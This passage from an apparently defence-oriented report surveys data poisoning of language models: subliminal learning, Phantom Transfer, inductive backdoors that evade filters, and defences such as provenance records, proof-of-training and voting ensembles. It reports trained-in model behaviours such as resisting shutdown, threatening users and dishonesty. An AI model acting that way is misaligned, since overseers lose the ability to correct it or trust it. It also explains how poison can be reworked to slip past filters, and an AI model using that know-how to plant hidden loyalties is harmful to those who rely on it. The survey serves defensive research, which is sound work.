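This study did not test filters, but a filter able to recognise the poisoned examples would recognise them at either stage. Splitting the poison could still make it harder to catch, because each dataset contains less of it and different organisations may be checking, such as a commercial developer and a military contractor. However, in the study, a round of clean preference training between two poisoned stages largely suppressed the first backdoor, and the later poison could not revive it.

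### Filtering for a known subject

Filters do much better when the developer knows what it wants to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that knew little about the biology relevant to weapons. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Software approved every document in the training corpus that contained fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of all documents. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, could judge the rest. The whole process used less than 1% as much computation as training.

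The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had caught, which made up 8.4% of the pretraining corpus. Models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on the remaining text did poorly on questions about the subject but showed no loss of general ability. They were still resistant to learning the subject after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

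Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared removing individual tokens from training data with removing whole documents. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless test subject. With tokens removed, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Both methods worked better on larger models.

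These results do not carry over to poisoning. A developer can describe biology or medicine, collect examples to train a classifier, and question the finished model to see whether the filter worked, but it cannot do any of this for a backdoor it doesn't know about.

Missed documents also matter more when filtering out poison than when filtering out a subject such as medicine. A filter that misses some medical text leaves the model with a little medical knowledge, which may be tolerable, although Rathi and Radford note a concern that models able to learn from few examples might pick up a subject from a handful of mislabelled ones. But 250 missed documents could be enough to create a backdoor.

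O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can prevent a model from acquiring precise knowledge but is less suited to preventing propensities, such as a tendency to write abusive text or comply with harmful requests. Other teams had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. A secret loyalty is a propensity, so the best results for filtering are weak evidence that it would prevent one.

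### Known attacks and new ones

The most impressive filter for unknown poison comes from research on images paired with text. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reasoned in *TraceGuard* that an attacker can disguise each poisoned example, but the examples must still push the model in the same direction. Their filter therefore looks for relationships across the whole dataset, such as repeated phrases or similar images with dissimilar captions. It does not require knowing the type of attack or what share of the data is poisoned.

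Across 19 published attacks, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The best competing filter removed an average of 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23% of the clean ones. In 13 of the 19 cases, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time against a model trained on the filtered data.

Li and colleagues also looked for ways to make it fail, and found several:

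- For one attack, the filter removed 91% of the poison, yet the success rate stayed at about 94%. Removing all of the poison brought it down to 1.6%.
- For another, it missed the poison at all four rates tested below 5%. The rates that matter in a web corpus are thousands of times lower.
- When an attacker who knew how the filter worked reworded the poison, the share caught fell from 100% to 13% in one case.
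- In datasets with no poison at all, it still discarded between 5% and 20% of the examples.

One test gave some support to the team's reasoning. A disguised attack got 99% of its poisoned examples past the filter, but the disguise cut the attack's success rate, measured without any filter, from 87% to 8%. Hiding from this filter can therefore make an attack much less effective, although it does not always do so.

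A filter's high score on known attacks does not limit how badly it can do against a new one. Suppose a filter stopped all 19 attacks in a test. If future attacks were random draws from the same population, we could be 95% confident that the filter would fail against fewer than about 15% of them. But attackers don't choose at random. They can run a published filter on their own poison, change whatever it catches, and use the version that gets through. The test result then applies only to attackers who reuse old methods.

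To leave 250 poisoned documents in a corpus, an attacker would have to plant about 15,600 if the filter caught 98.4% of them, but only 286 if it caught 13%. A filter with a good record against known attacks can therefore make copying them much harder but barely slow an adversary with the skill to design a new one. Knowing the attack in advance may not be enough to stop it. Draganov and colleagues used training text written by another AI model to build an attack that survived filters given exact descriptions of what to look for.

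## Training data written by other AI models

The attack that survived those filters used synthetic data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) describes synthetic data as becoming central to training leading models. Synthetic data creates a new difficulty for reviewers because a model can pass on a trait through text that shows no sign of it.

### Why military projects use synthetic data

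Buyers can rarely find out how much of a commercial model's training data is synthetic, because developers seldom disclose how much text came from each source.

Defence projects have published more about their training data, a large share of which is synthetic. Language models wrote all of EdgeRunner AI's fine-tuning records and all of SALUTE's military question-and-answer pairs. SALUTE's general examples came from a public collection that may also include model-written answers.

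Armed forces have practical reasons to use training data written by other models. They own manuals and reports, but an assistant learns from questions paired with good answers, and few of those exist for military subjects. If an officer needed five minutes to write each of EdgeRunner AI's 1.6 million records, the full set would take about 67 person-years. Using a model also helps with secrecy. Under the Pentagon's plan for training on classified data, company staff would need a clearance to see the documents, but a model running inside the accredited data centre could turn them into training examples without any extra people reading them.

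### Subliminal learning

In July 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from data unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as owls, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. Software discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researchers fine-tune a student model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about owls, and ask it to name its favourite animal. The student answers "owl" much more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

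Cloud and colleagues also passed on traits, including misaligned behaviour, through computer code and written reasoning. They asked other language models to find the traits in the data, and none could.

A supplier might use a model that favours Larkfield Tea when writing thousands of stock-counting exercises to train the barracks kitchen's assistant. None of the exercises would mention tea, but the assistant might begin to recommend Larkfield after training on them.

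### The theorem for models with a shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to expect this when teacher and student begin as copies of the same model. Treat each model's weights as one long list of numbers. Let d be the change that turned the shared starting model into the teacher, and let δ be the change in the student after one small training step on the teacher's output. The squared distance between student and teacher then changes by

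‖δ − d‖² − ‖d‖² = ‖δ‖² − 2(δ · d)

The inner product δ · d multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. It is positive when the two changes point in broadly the same direction. For a small enough step, ‖δ‖² is negligible, so a positive inner product means the student has moved closer to the teacher, as *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out.

The theorem gives conditions under which the inner product is positive, whatever the training text is about. At the start, d is the only reason the teacher's outputs differ from the student's. Training reduces the difference in outputs by changing the student's weights in a direction that overlaps with d. The student's weights therefore move towards the teacher's as a whole, including the parts of d that produce the love of owls.

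*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem's guarantee covers only the student's first update and requires the teacher's change to be detectable in its outputs. Later updates start from different weights, and the theorem does not ensure that they continue in the same direction.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured the overlap throughout the training of a very small model. The teacher could recognise handwritten digits. The student, which had the same starting weights, learned only to match three spare outputs unrelated to digits, using images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% by chance. The overlap was positive in 78% of training steps but averaged less than 0.01, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. When they removed the overlapping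 part from each update, digit accuracy fell to 10%, but the student learned its assigned task equally well. A developer could use this method to remove a trait only if it already knew which trait to look for.

### Transfer between model families

The theorem does not apply to a teacher and student from different families, because they have no common starting point. Cloud and colleagues found almost no transfer when they trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

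*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how the trait passes from teacher to student. It traces most of the effect to a single direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its activations in that direction, and the student learns a similar shift. When the team cancelled the shift in the teacher, the data it generated passed on almost none of the trait. Cancelling it in the trained student removed more than half of the effect, so the direction does not fully explain the trait's transfer. The direction was also specific to each model. A direction taken from an OLMo model made that model worse at predicting numbers generated by a Qwen teacher.

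Hadley and Gultepe reached a compatible result by adding random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared. The transfer grew by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in another. The noise should have weakened the transfer if it depended on meaningful associations, such as a cat-loving model writing more nines. The signal therefore seems to depend largely on accidental quirks that copies of a model share, which would explain why an outside reader finds nothing in the data.

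Using a teacher from a different model family than the student reduces this kind of transfer but doesn't always prevent it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports fine-tuning thousands of small student models on number lists and comparing them with students whose teachers had no planted preference. The table shows how many students ended with a stronger preference than every student in the comparison group, and the typical gain among those students.

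| Teacher and student | Students above the whole comparison group | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

These models had about 1 billion parameters or fewer, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required training long enough to damage the student's general ability. A buyer still gets real protection against this version of the effect by making sure the teacher and student come from different families.

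The effect can also be fragile within a model family. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In one setting, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the standing instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13% without any instructions. The original model's rate was 9%. The effect disappeared when the team trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no effect when all the weights were trained, but Tang and colleagues found one in a model with 160 million parameters. This disagreement matters less to a buyer whose contractor uses LoRA, because all three teams observed the effect with LoRA.

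### Phantom Transfer

Number lists are unusual training data for an assistant, so Draganov and colleagues tested whether the effect could also occur in ordinary instruction data and cross between model families. They used Google's Gemma-3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as teachers, instructing them to feel positively about one of four subjects: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The teachers wrote short answers to about 52,000 everyday requests, and the team removed answers that referred to the subject. The remaining data looked like a dataset for training a model to give short answers.

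The team measured success by asking each student 50 versions of a question about its favourite leader, country or religion. Nearly every combination of teacher and student worked, including Gemma-3 teaching GPT-4.1. The main exception was when GPT-4.1 was the teacher and Stalin was the intended favourite, perhaps because GPT-4.1 would not adopt the attitude. In three further models trained on data from Gemma-3, success ranged from 6% to 96%, while models trained on clean data scored zero.

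The filters failed even with information that no real reviewer would have. One version of the language-model judge received a full description of the attack, including the subject and the model that wrote the data. The table shows what this judge caught in the data from Gemma-3, and how often GPT-4.1 named the subject after training on each version of that data.

| Subject | Poisoned examples caught by the informed judge | Success with 10% of examples removed at random | Success after the informed judge | Success after paraphrasing |
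|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 1.4% | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 2.3% | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 2.8% | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.8% | 50% | 56% | 44% |

No filter in this comparison caught more than 5.8% of the poisoned examples, and the filters flagged clean data about as often. Four statistical outlier detectors also failed to stop the attack. A classifier that the team trained on real poisoned examples stopped it only in the case of Stalin.

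The judge's low figure is partly a result of the test's design, because the same judge model, with a similar description, had already screened the data when the team made it. The test therefore measured what the judge could find on a second look. The classifier's failure is more informative because it was trained on the poison itself. It could tell the four subjects and clean text apart only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

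In tests by Draganov and colleagues, having another model reword every answer lowered the average success rate from 57% to 39% in GPT-4.1 and from 60% to 33% in the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. They call the reductions from paraphrasing marginal, which understates them. Each result is based on only 50 questions, so a gap of less than about 20 points in any single result could be chance, but the averages suggest that rewording weakens the effect without removing it. Graf and colleagues found a similar pattern in web text, where rewriting removed crude poisons but kept about two-thirds of planted claims.

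Auditing the finished models gave mixed results. When the team asked models about their preferences, a judge noticed something wrong in every test of the pro-Reagan models, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. The automated auditor Petri barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. Direct questions worked much less well on a backdoored version, in which mentions of Reagan triggered a preference for Catholicism.

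### Limits of the Phantom Transfer result

These experiments do not show that a few hundred such examples could poison a model. In most of them, the teacher model wrote the entire fine-tuning set under the planted instruction, so the poison rate was 100%. Even in the backdoor experiment, 25,000 of the 50,000 examples were poisoned.

When the team mixed clean examples with the poisoned ones, the effect depended on the percentage of the data that was poisoned. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples and 3,000 clean ones had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for simple backdoors. If the percentage also determines the effect in larger sets, an attacker would need 20,000 poisoned examples to reach the same 40% share in a military fine-tuning set of 50,000.

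The planted trait was also mild. A model that names Reagan as its favourite president has not learned to hide that preference or act on it. Nobody has shown that this method can install a secret loyalty, the threat that motivated the study. The strength of the effect was hard to predict. Across 30 public figures, many student models shifted towards the chosen person, while others hardly changed.

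Human reviewers might do better than the filters. Draganov and colleagues thought the examples looked harmless, but they did not formally test this with people who had not made the data.

The effect was strong when requests allowed many different answers, such as asking for a story, and much weaker when they were more constrained. With 5,000 examples, success rates were above 50% for open-ended requests and below 20% for constrained ones. This is mildly reassuring for military use, because questions about doctrine mostly have one correct answer and so probably leave a teacher model less room to pass anything on than requests for summaries, advice or assessments do.

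A poison rate of 100% is more plausible for synthetic data than for web text, because one model may well write every example in a fine-tuning set, whereas no outsider could write a whole web corpus. Anyone who had tampered with that model could poison the set without inserting any documents.

### Harmless examples with a harmful total

Reading documents one at a time can fail even without a teacher model, and even if the reviewer judges every document correctly. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, December 2025) describes small datasets whose examples are harmless individually but together teach a model something unexpected. Training on outdated names for birds made a model behave as if it were living in the 19th century. Training on innocuous facts about Hitler made a model adopt his persona.

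Filters can catch such datasets. To check that their filters worked, Draganov and colleagues ran them on two, the Hitler facts and a set about Israeli dishes. A judge that was told what to look for removed every example in both. A word-count filter given similar help caught all of the first set and none of the second. But a reviewer would normally have no description of the hidden effect.

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can predict a dataset's effects by reading it. They used automated search to produce 6,575 small datasets that looked roughly like ordinary post-training data but made models trained on them more likely to show at least one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or threatening the user. They then asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and pick the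 behaviour each would cause. The 21 who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because most datasets caused several of the behaviours.

A leading language model scored 86% on the same datasets, but about two-thirds of them made models more likely to resist shutdown, so anyone who gave that answer every time would have scored about 67%, which is higher than the researchers' score. Under stricter scoring, which accepted only the behaviour that each dataset was designed to cause, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, against 12.5% by chance. Automated review was clearly better than human review on this measure, but it still missed the intended behaviour in more than four in ten datasets.

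The researchers had a harder task than a reviewer with plenty of time, because they spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset and usually looked at only ten of its roughly 150 examples. Their task was easier in that they knew every dataset had a side effect and could choose it from a list of eight. They did worst on the datasets that looked most natural, scoring only seven points above chance.

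These datasets made up all of the fine-tuning data, as in Phantom Transfer, so the experiment does not show what 150 such examples would do among 50,000 others. The effects were often modest, and some did not reappear when the team trained a model again. The team searched for the datasets using a single model of 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of them also affected all five of the other models it tried. Among the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict, 53% did.

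This can happen without an attacker. Ye and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic found, only after releasing Claude Opus 4.7, that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made the model more dishonest.

### How weak signals add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a general explanation. Almost every training example makes any given behaviour very slightly more or less likely, even if the two have no obvious connection. In an ordinary dataset these effects mostly cancel out, but if many examples push a behaviour in the same direction, they can add up to a visible change.

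Suppose each of 10,000 examples shifts a model by one unit, too little for anyone to notice. The total shift will typically be about 100 units (the square root of 10,000) if the directions are random, but 10,000 units if they are all the same. A judge that scores one example at a time would measure a shift of one unit in both cases.

Aden-Ali and colleagues tested the idea on real preference data. By choosing subsets of an existing collection, they produced models that favoured an animal, took on the persona of an evil ruler or replied in a language that did not appear in the subset. The same subsets affected models from different families. The choice of examples caused these effects, and nobody had to write or alter any text, so a reviewer who only confirmed that every example was genuine would have missed the cause.

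This account fits Phantom Transfer better than the one based on shared quirks. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar text learn similar associations between ways of writing and subjects such as Britain or Catholicism. Ordinary prose could carry those associations between model families, whereas lists of numbers mostly could not. The team calls this a possible explanation and has not identified the features responsible. It also tried to reproduce its results by shifting the teacher's activations, which Blank and colleagues had found very effective with numbers, but success stayed below 20% in most cases.

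In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, notes from an MIT lecture, Syla and Li (2026) write that such data is best understood as strengthening tendencies a model already has. If that is right, a preference for a well-known country would be easier to pass on than detailed instructions for a task the student model had never learned.

### Using the student model to inspect the data

If only a model can detect the signal, a reviewer can use a model to look for it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) introduces SALVE, a method that searches for the instruction under which the student model would be most likely to write the suspect dataset. If the teacher model was instructed to love cats, the search should produce a similar instruction.

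SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists generated by teacher models that each favoured one of four animals. An earlier method of the same type identified it in 7 runs. Seven other methods never did, including one in which an outside language model read the data and proposed instructions. SALVE sometimes found the trait even in data that had not changed the student model's behaviour. When the team mixed the biased lists with unrelated numbers, SALVE identified the animal whenever the mixture still affected the student's behaviour. It also worked on preference data selected with Aden-Ali and colleagues' method, for almost every student model tested.

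These results weaken the claim that subliminal data is undetectable, but they do not show that a ministry could rely on SALVE to detect it. SALVE was much less reliable when the team planted the preference by shifting the teacher's activations, and a hostile teacher's bias may not come from a written instruction. The method also requires access to the student model's weights. A supplier can run it on its own models and an armed force can run it on an open-weight model, but a buyer of a proprietary model would have to ask the supplier to run it.

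In another early result, Hadley and Gultepe found that a simple measurement of how the data would change the original model correlated with the planted preference before any training. The result applies to teachers biased through their activations, the case in which SALVE struggled.

### Vetting the teacher and its own training data

A review of synthetic data therefore has to cover the model that wrote the text as well as the text itself. In one respect this is easier than reviewing a pretraining corpus, which may have millions of authors whom nobody can question. A synthetic set may have been written by only one or two models, and a reviewer can test them with as many prompts as the budget allows. A ministry can also choose a teacher model from a different family than the student, which sharply reduces transfer through quirks the two models share, but not the kind of transfer that Draganov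 and colleagues produced.

However, questioning the teacher would miss a backdoor whose trigger the reviewer never tried. It can also fail to show how much of a preference the teacher will pass on. Tang and colleagues found that some of their teachers expressed a preference about equally strongly but passed on very different amounts of it, depending on how the teachers' own training documents had presented it. They conclude that understanding what a teacher passes on requires examining its training data as well as the preferences it expresses.

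Some training methods produce no teacher-written text to review. In on-policy distillation, which Tang and colleagues say is increasingly common in post-training, the student model writes the text and the teacher model supplies a probability for each possible next token. Even after the team removed passages that mentioned an animal the teacher preferred, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. A few hundred distinct passages, used repeatedly, had about 90% of the effect of 20,000. A reviewer who read all of these passages would see only the student's writing, because the teacher's influence was in the probabilities, which a training run need not save.

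The teacher's data may in turn come from other models. EdgeRunner AI, for example, used three models to prepare the training records for a fourth. If each of the four had learned from two earlier models, and each of those from two more, a complete review would cover 28 models and all their training data. If some of the models shared ancestors, there would be fewer to review, but a flaw in a shared ancestor could reach the student through several models.

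A reviewer following this chain will soon reach a proprietary model whose developer does not publish its training data, or an open-weight model released without its training data. Even a cooperative developer can trace the chain further back only if someone recorded at the time which model wrote which text.

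## What provenance records and curated corpora can prove

A developer can keep several kinds of records about its training data, including which model wrote which text. It can also restrict what enters the corpus, or train in a way that limits the damage any one document can do. Each of these controls proves something limited, but none proves that the data is free of poison. Their costs range from almost nothing to more than a billion dollars.

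### Hashes and signatures

The simplest record is a hash of each file. It protects against tampering after a review, and against the attack Carlini and colleagues demonstrated, in which someone changes the content at a dataset's URLs before it is downloaded. It does not protect against poison that was already in the file when the hash was recorded.

An intruder who can replace both the file and its hash leaves no sign of the change. *AI Integrity* therefore recommends storage that nobody can overwrite, approval by more than one person for any change to a dataset, and regular re-hashing. It also recommends recording the web address and date of each pretraining document, every filter and edit, and the model that wrote each synthetic example. Storage is a minor expense. At about four characters per token, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens takes up roughly 60 terabytes, which fits on a few large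 hard drives. Staff time costs more, and *AI Integrity* warns that many of its measures create enough friction to deter companies from adopting them.

A digital signature links the hash to a particular organisation. The organisation uses a secret key to produce a code that anyone can check, so a buyer can confirm that the organisation vouched for exactly this file. The organisation may still have been wrong about what the file contained.

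Signatures also help only if someone checks them. Nvidia signs the models in its catalogue, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), but users must set up the check themselves when they download a model. A signature does not record the route a file took, since a file uploaded to two distribution sites has the same signature on both (*Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, 2026). Suppliers also often compress a model to run on cheaper hardware, which changes the file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines the resulting difference between the signed model and the one in use.

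Besides signing files, a developer can sign statements about how a model was trained. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists statements a developer can attach to a finished model, including which dataset versions, data sampling rules, training code and settings were used. The signature ties these statements to one exact model file, so nobody can pass them off as describing a different one. A dishonest developer could still sign a false statement.

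*AIBoMGen* (2026) reduces that risk by having a separate platform run the training and write the record. Developers supply data and settings but cannot run their own code, because that could let them falsify the record. As a result, the prototype accepts only a few approved kinds of training, none of which produces a language model. Secure hardware could eventually allow more freedom, but *Atlas* (2025), a similar framework, lists protection for specialised AI chips as future work.

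### Checking that the declared data is the data used

Suppose a ministry's reviewers approve a dataset, and the supplier then trains on that dataset plus a few hundred undeclared documents. Every hash of the approved files would still match. The ministry needs evidence about the training run to rule out such additions.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls this problem "Proof-of-Training-Data". In its scheme, the developer gives a verifier the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier then applies three kinds of test.

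The first relies on short-term memory. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. For a document d, the test computes

M(d) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. M should jump at the checkpoint that follows the part of training where d supposedly appeared. If it does not, the developer probably skipped that data or invented the checkpoint.

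The second test makes it hard to invent a dataset afterwards. The developer has to derive the starting weights and the order of the documents from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one character in one document would produce a different order, which would no longer fit the checkpoints. In the third test, the verifier repeats selected stretches of training and compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones.

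The new tests used about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any repeated stretches of training. They worked well against large deceptions, but the memory test cannot find undeclared documents because the verifier does not know what to look for, so Choi and colleagues looked for unusually large changes in the weights. In a model with 124 million parameters, they could detect extra text equal to 5% of one stretch of training, or about 24 million tokens. That is roughly 58 times as much text as the 250 documents used to plant the gibberish backdoor.

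The researchers write that an efficient verifier is nearly certain to miss a change to a few data points, and that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, and the verifier needs access to the developer's data, weights and code.

Repeating more of the training would catch smaller additions, but the verifier needs to know the weights before and after each step, and saving them all takes a lot of storage. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each. If it trained on 5.9 trillion tokens in steps of 8 million, the saved copies would fill about 47 petabytes, or 2,000 times as much space as the training text.

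Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, avoid this by logging a short fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data at each step. Each entry depends on the one before, so altering an old entry would invalidate everything after it. During training, a checking program repeats randomly chosen steps to see whether the declared data produces the recorded result.

If the program repeats a share q of the steps, and undeclared data affected s steps, the chance of catching at least one is

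1 − (1 − q)ˢ

Liu and Sharma repeated 1% of the training steps. At that rate, the chance of detecting 250 undeclared documents would be 92% if each fell in a different step, but about 10% if they affected only ten steps. Raising the chance in the ten-step case to 95% would mean repeating 26% of the training. A buyer therefore has to decide how small a deception it wants to catch before agreeing on how much of the training to repeat.

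In experiments on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, Liu and Sharma detected undeclared data almost every time at levels known to poison a model, provided the data was spread evenly through training. With their method, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. If the same slowdown held for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model, it would add about $520,000 to the estimated $2.75 million training cost.

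This is a big improvement on the 2023 method, but the fast version assumes that the developer cannot forge or modify a disguised checking program running on its own computers. That assumption may be reasonable for academic research, which is the use Liu and Sharma had in mind. A ministry worried that a hostile state has infiltrated its supplier should want stronger protection, such as running the check on hardware the supplier does not control.

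Cryptographers are working on proofs that would not require such trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show a verifier that they carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the data behind it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties such a proof to a list of approved data, so the proof fails if the developer uses an undeclared example. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that a developer can prove each update to the weights and combine the proofs into one certificate for the whole training run. Fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on is the natural place to start, because the large original model stays fixed. However, Liu and Sharma write that these methods are usually too slow to be practical, and cite one that needs up to a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters.

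Proving training on a small military fine-tuning set might still be manageable. At 50 examples per step, a set of 50,000 would take 1,000 steps. If, for illustration, each step took two minutes to prove, the proofs would take about 33 hours. Pretraining would take far longer to prove because it has many more steps, each covering much more text. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) argues that this could be done for leading models, but the paper is a proposal and says that no technical means of verifying training exists today.

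Buyers should also check what a "proof of training" covers. The proof in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies that a model achieves a claimed score without revealing the training data, so it does not show which data the developer used. Even with a perfect proof that the developer used the declared dataset, someone would still have to judge its contents.

### A limit on documents per website

A developer can make poisoning harder by taking only a few documents from each website. With a limit of five per website, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the corpus must spread them across at least 50 websites.

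A state could run fifty websites without much difficulty. The Pravda network has more than 190, so it could contribute 950 documents without exceeding the limit. The limit is much more effective against attacks that need many documents. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 to plant a reliable agent backdoor, which would require 100,000 websites under the limit.

A strict limit also shrinks the corpus. The next table assumes, for illustration, that a developer can draw on 50 million websites and that each has as many documents as the limit allows.

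| Limit per website | Websites needed for 250 poisoned documents | Largest possible corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 50 million documents |
| 5 | 50 | 250 million documents |
| 50 | 5 | 2.5 billion documents |
| 250 | 1 | 12.5 billion documents |

At 1,000 tokens per document, a limit of five documents per website would leave 250 billion tokens, less than 2% of a 15-trillion-token corpus. A limit loose enough to preserve most of the corpus would let one website supply all 250 poisoned documents. Developers could exempt large sources they trust, such as Wikipedia, but the public can edit some of them.

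The limit also counts websites rather than authors, so someone who leaves one comment on each of 250 unrelated websites would satisfy even the strictest rule in the table. Removing comments, as Graf and colleagues suggest, would prevent this. A developer could also group websites that share an owner or publish the same material, though an attacker can hide ownership more easily than a developer can discover it.

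### A guarantee from voting

Some methods limit the effect of poisoned documents without having to find them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a hash of each training example to assign it to one of several separate slices, trains a model on each slice, and has the models vote on every answer. A poisoned example falls into only one slice, so it can affect only one model.

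Suppose the winning answer gets a votes and the runner-up gets b. In the worst case, one poisoned example takes complete control of its model and switches that model's vote from the winner to the runner-up. The winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains one, so the margin shrinks by two. After k poisoned examples, the margin is at least

a − b − 2k

The winner cannot change while this number is above zero. With m models, the margin is at most m, when they all agree. The method can therefore withstand at most m/2 poisoned examples, so withstanding 250 takes at least 500 models, or 501 if ties go against the original answer.

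In practice m has to be larger, because the models disagree. If 80% vote for the winner and 10% for the runner-up, the margin is 70% of m, so m has to be at least 715. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the new version may fall into a different slice.

Unlike a filter's test record, the guarantee does not depend on what the poison looks like. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the attacker plants them by poisoning training data.

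Voting lowers accuracy because each model is trained on only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi measured this on three collections of small images, and the table gives the results for two of them. The last column shows how many added or removed training images the vote could withstand while still classifying half of the test images correctly.

| Task | Slices | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
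|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000 images) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (60,000 images) | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Animals and vehicles (50,000 images) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Animals and vehicles (50,000 images) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Animals and vehicles (50,000 images) | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

The vote was accurate on the easy task even though each model had seen only 20 to 50 images, but on the harder task, adding slices made the models so poor that the guarantee weakened. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is correct, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. There may therefore be no way to get a similar guarantee with much less loss of accuracy.

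### Voting at language-model scale

Dividing a corpus of 15 trillion tokens among 500 models would give each 30 billion. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. If every model instead had its own full-sized corpus, 500 training runs like that of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model would cost about $1.4 billion. They would also need almost 3,000 trillion tokens of separate text, nearly 100 times as much as RedPajama-v2 contains. Either way, all 500 models would have to run for every answer.

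Voting is far more practical for fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, divided 50,000 examples into 500 slices and fine-tuned a copy of the same one-billion-parameter model on each. The models then voted on which of 150 software tools to use for each request. For the median request, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples to change the winning tool. The vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

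Training all 500 copies and getting them ready for use took under two hours on one graphics processor. Answering took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 because the processor ran the copies one after another. Running them in parallel on enough processors would bring the time back to 0.3 seconds. For a military fine-tuning set where defenders plan for 50 poisoned examples, as few as 100 copies might be enough if they nearly always agreed.

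Voting works best when the possible answers form a short list, such as which tool to use or whether a message is urgent. In free text, models can express the same answer in many ways, which splits the vote. Ghitu and Wicker tested this with 20 copies of another one-billion-parameter model. Even with the best voting rule, they could guarantee only about the first eight tokens of a response against one poisoned example, and less than one token on average against nine. They had more success guaranteeing that a particular harmful sentence would not appear, but someone has to specify that sentence in advance.

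The other limit is that all the copies start from the same pretrained model. If that model already has a backdoor, every copy may inherit it, and all of them could vote for the attacker's answer. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, which a ministry could also check by reading it.

The guarantee assumes the worst case, in which one poisoned example is enough to control a model. In a practical test, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a preference dataset, far more than the guarantee covers. Voting among 20 models cut the attack's highest success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. Voting may therefore be worthwhile even where the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

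### Models trained only on vetted text

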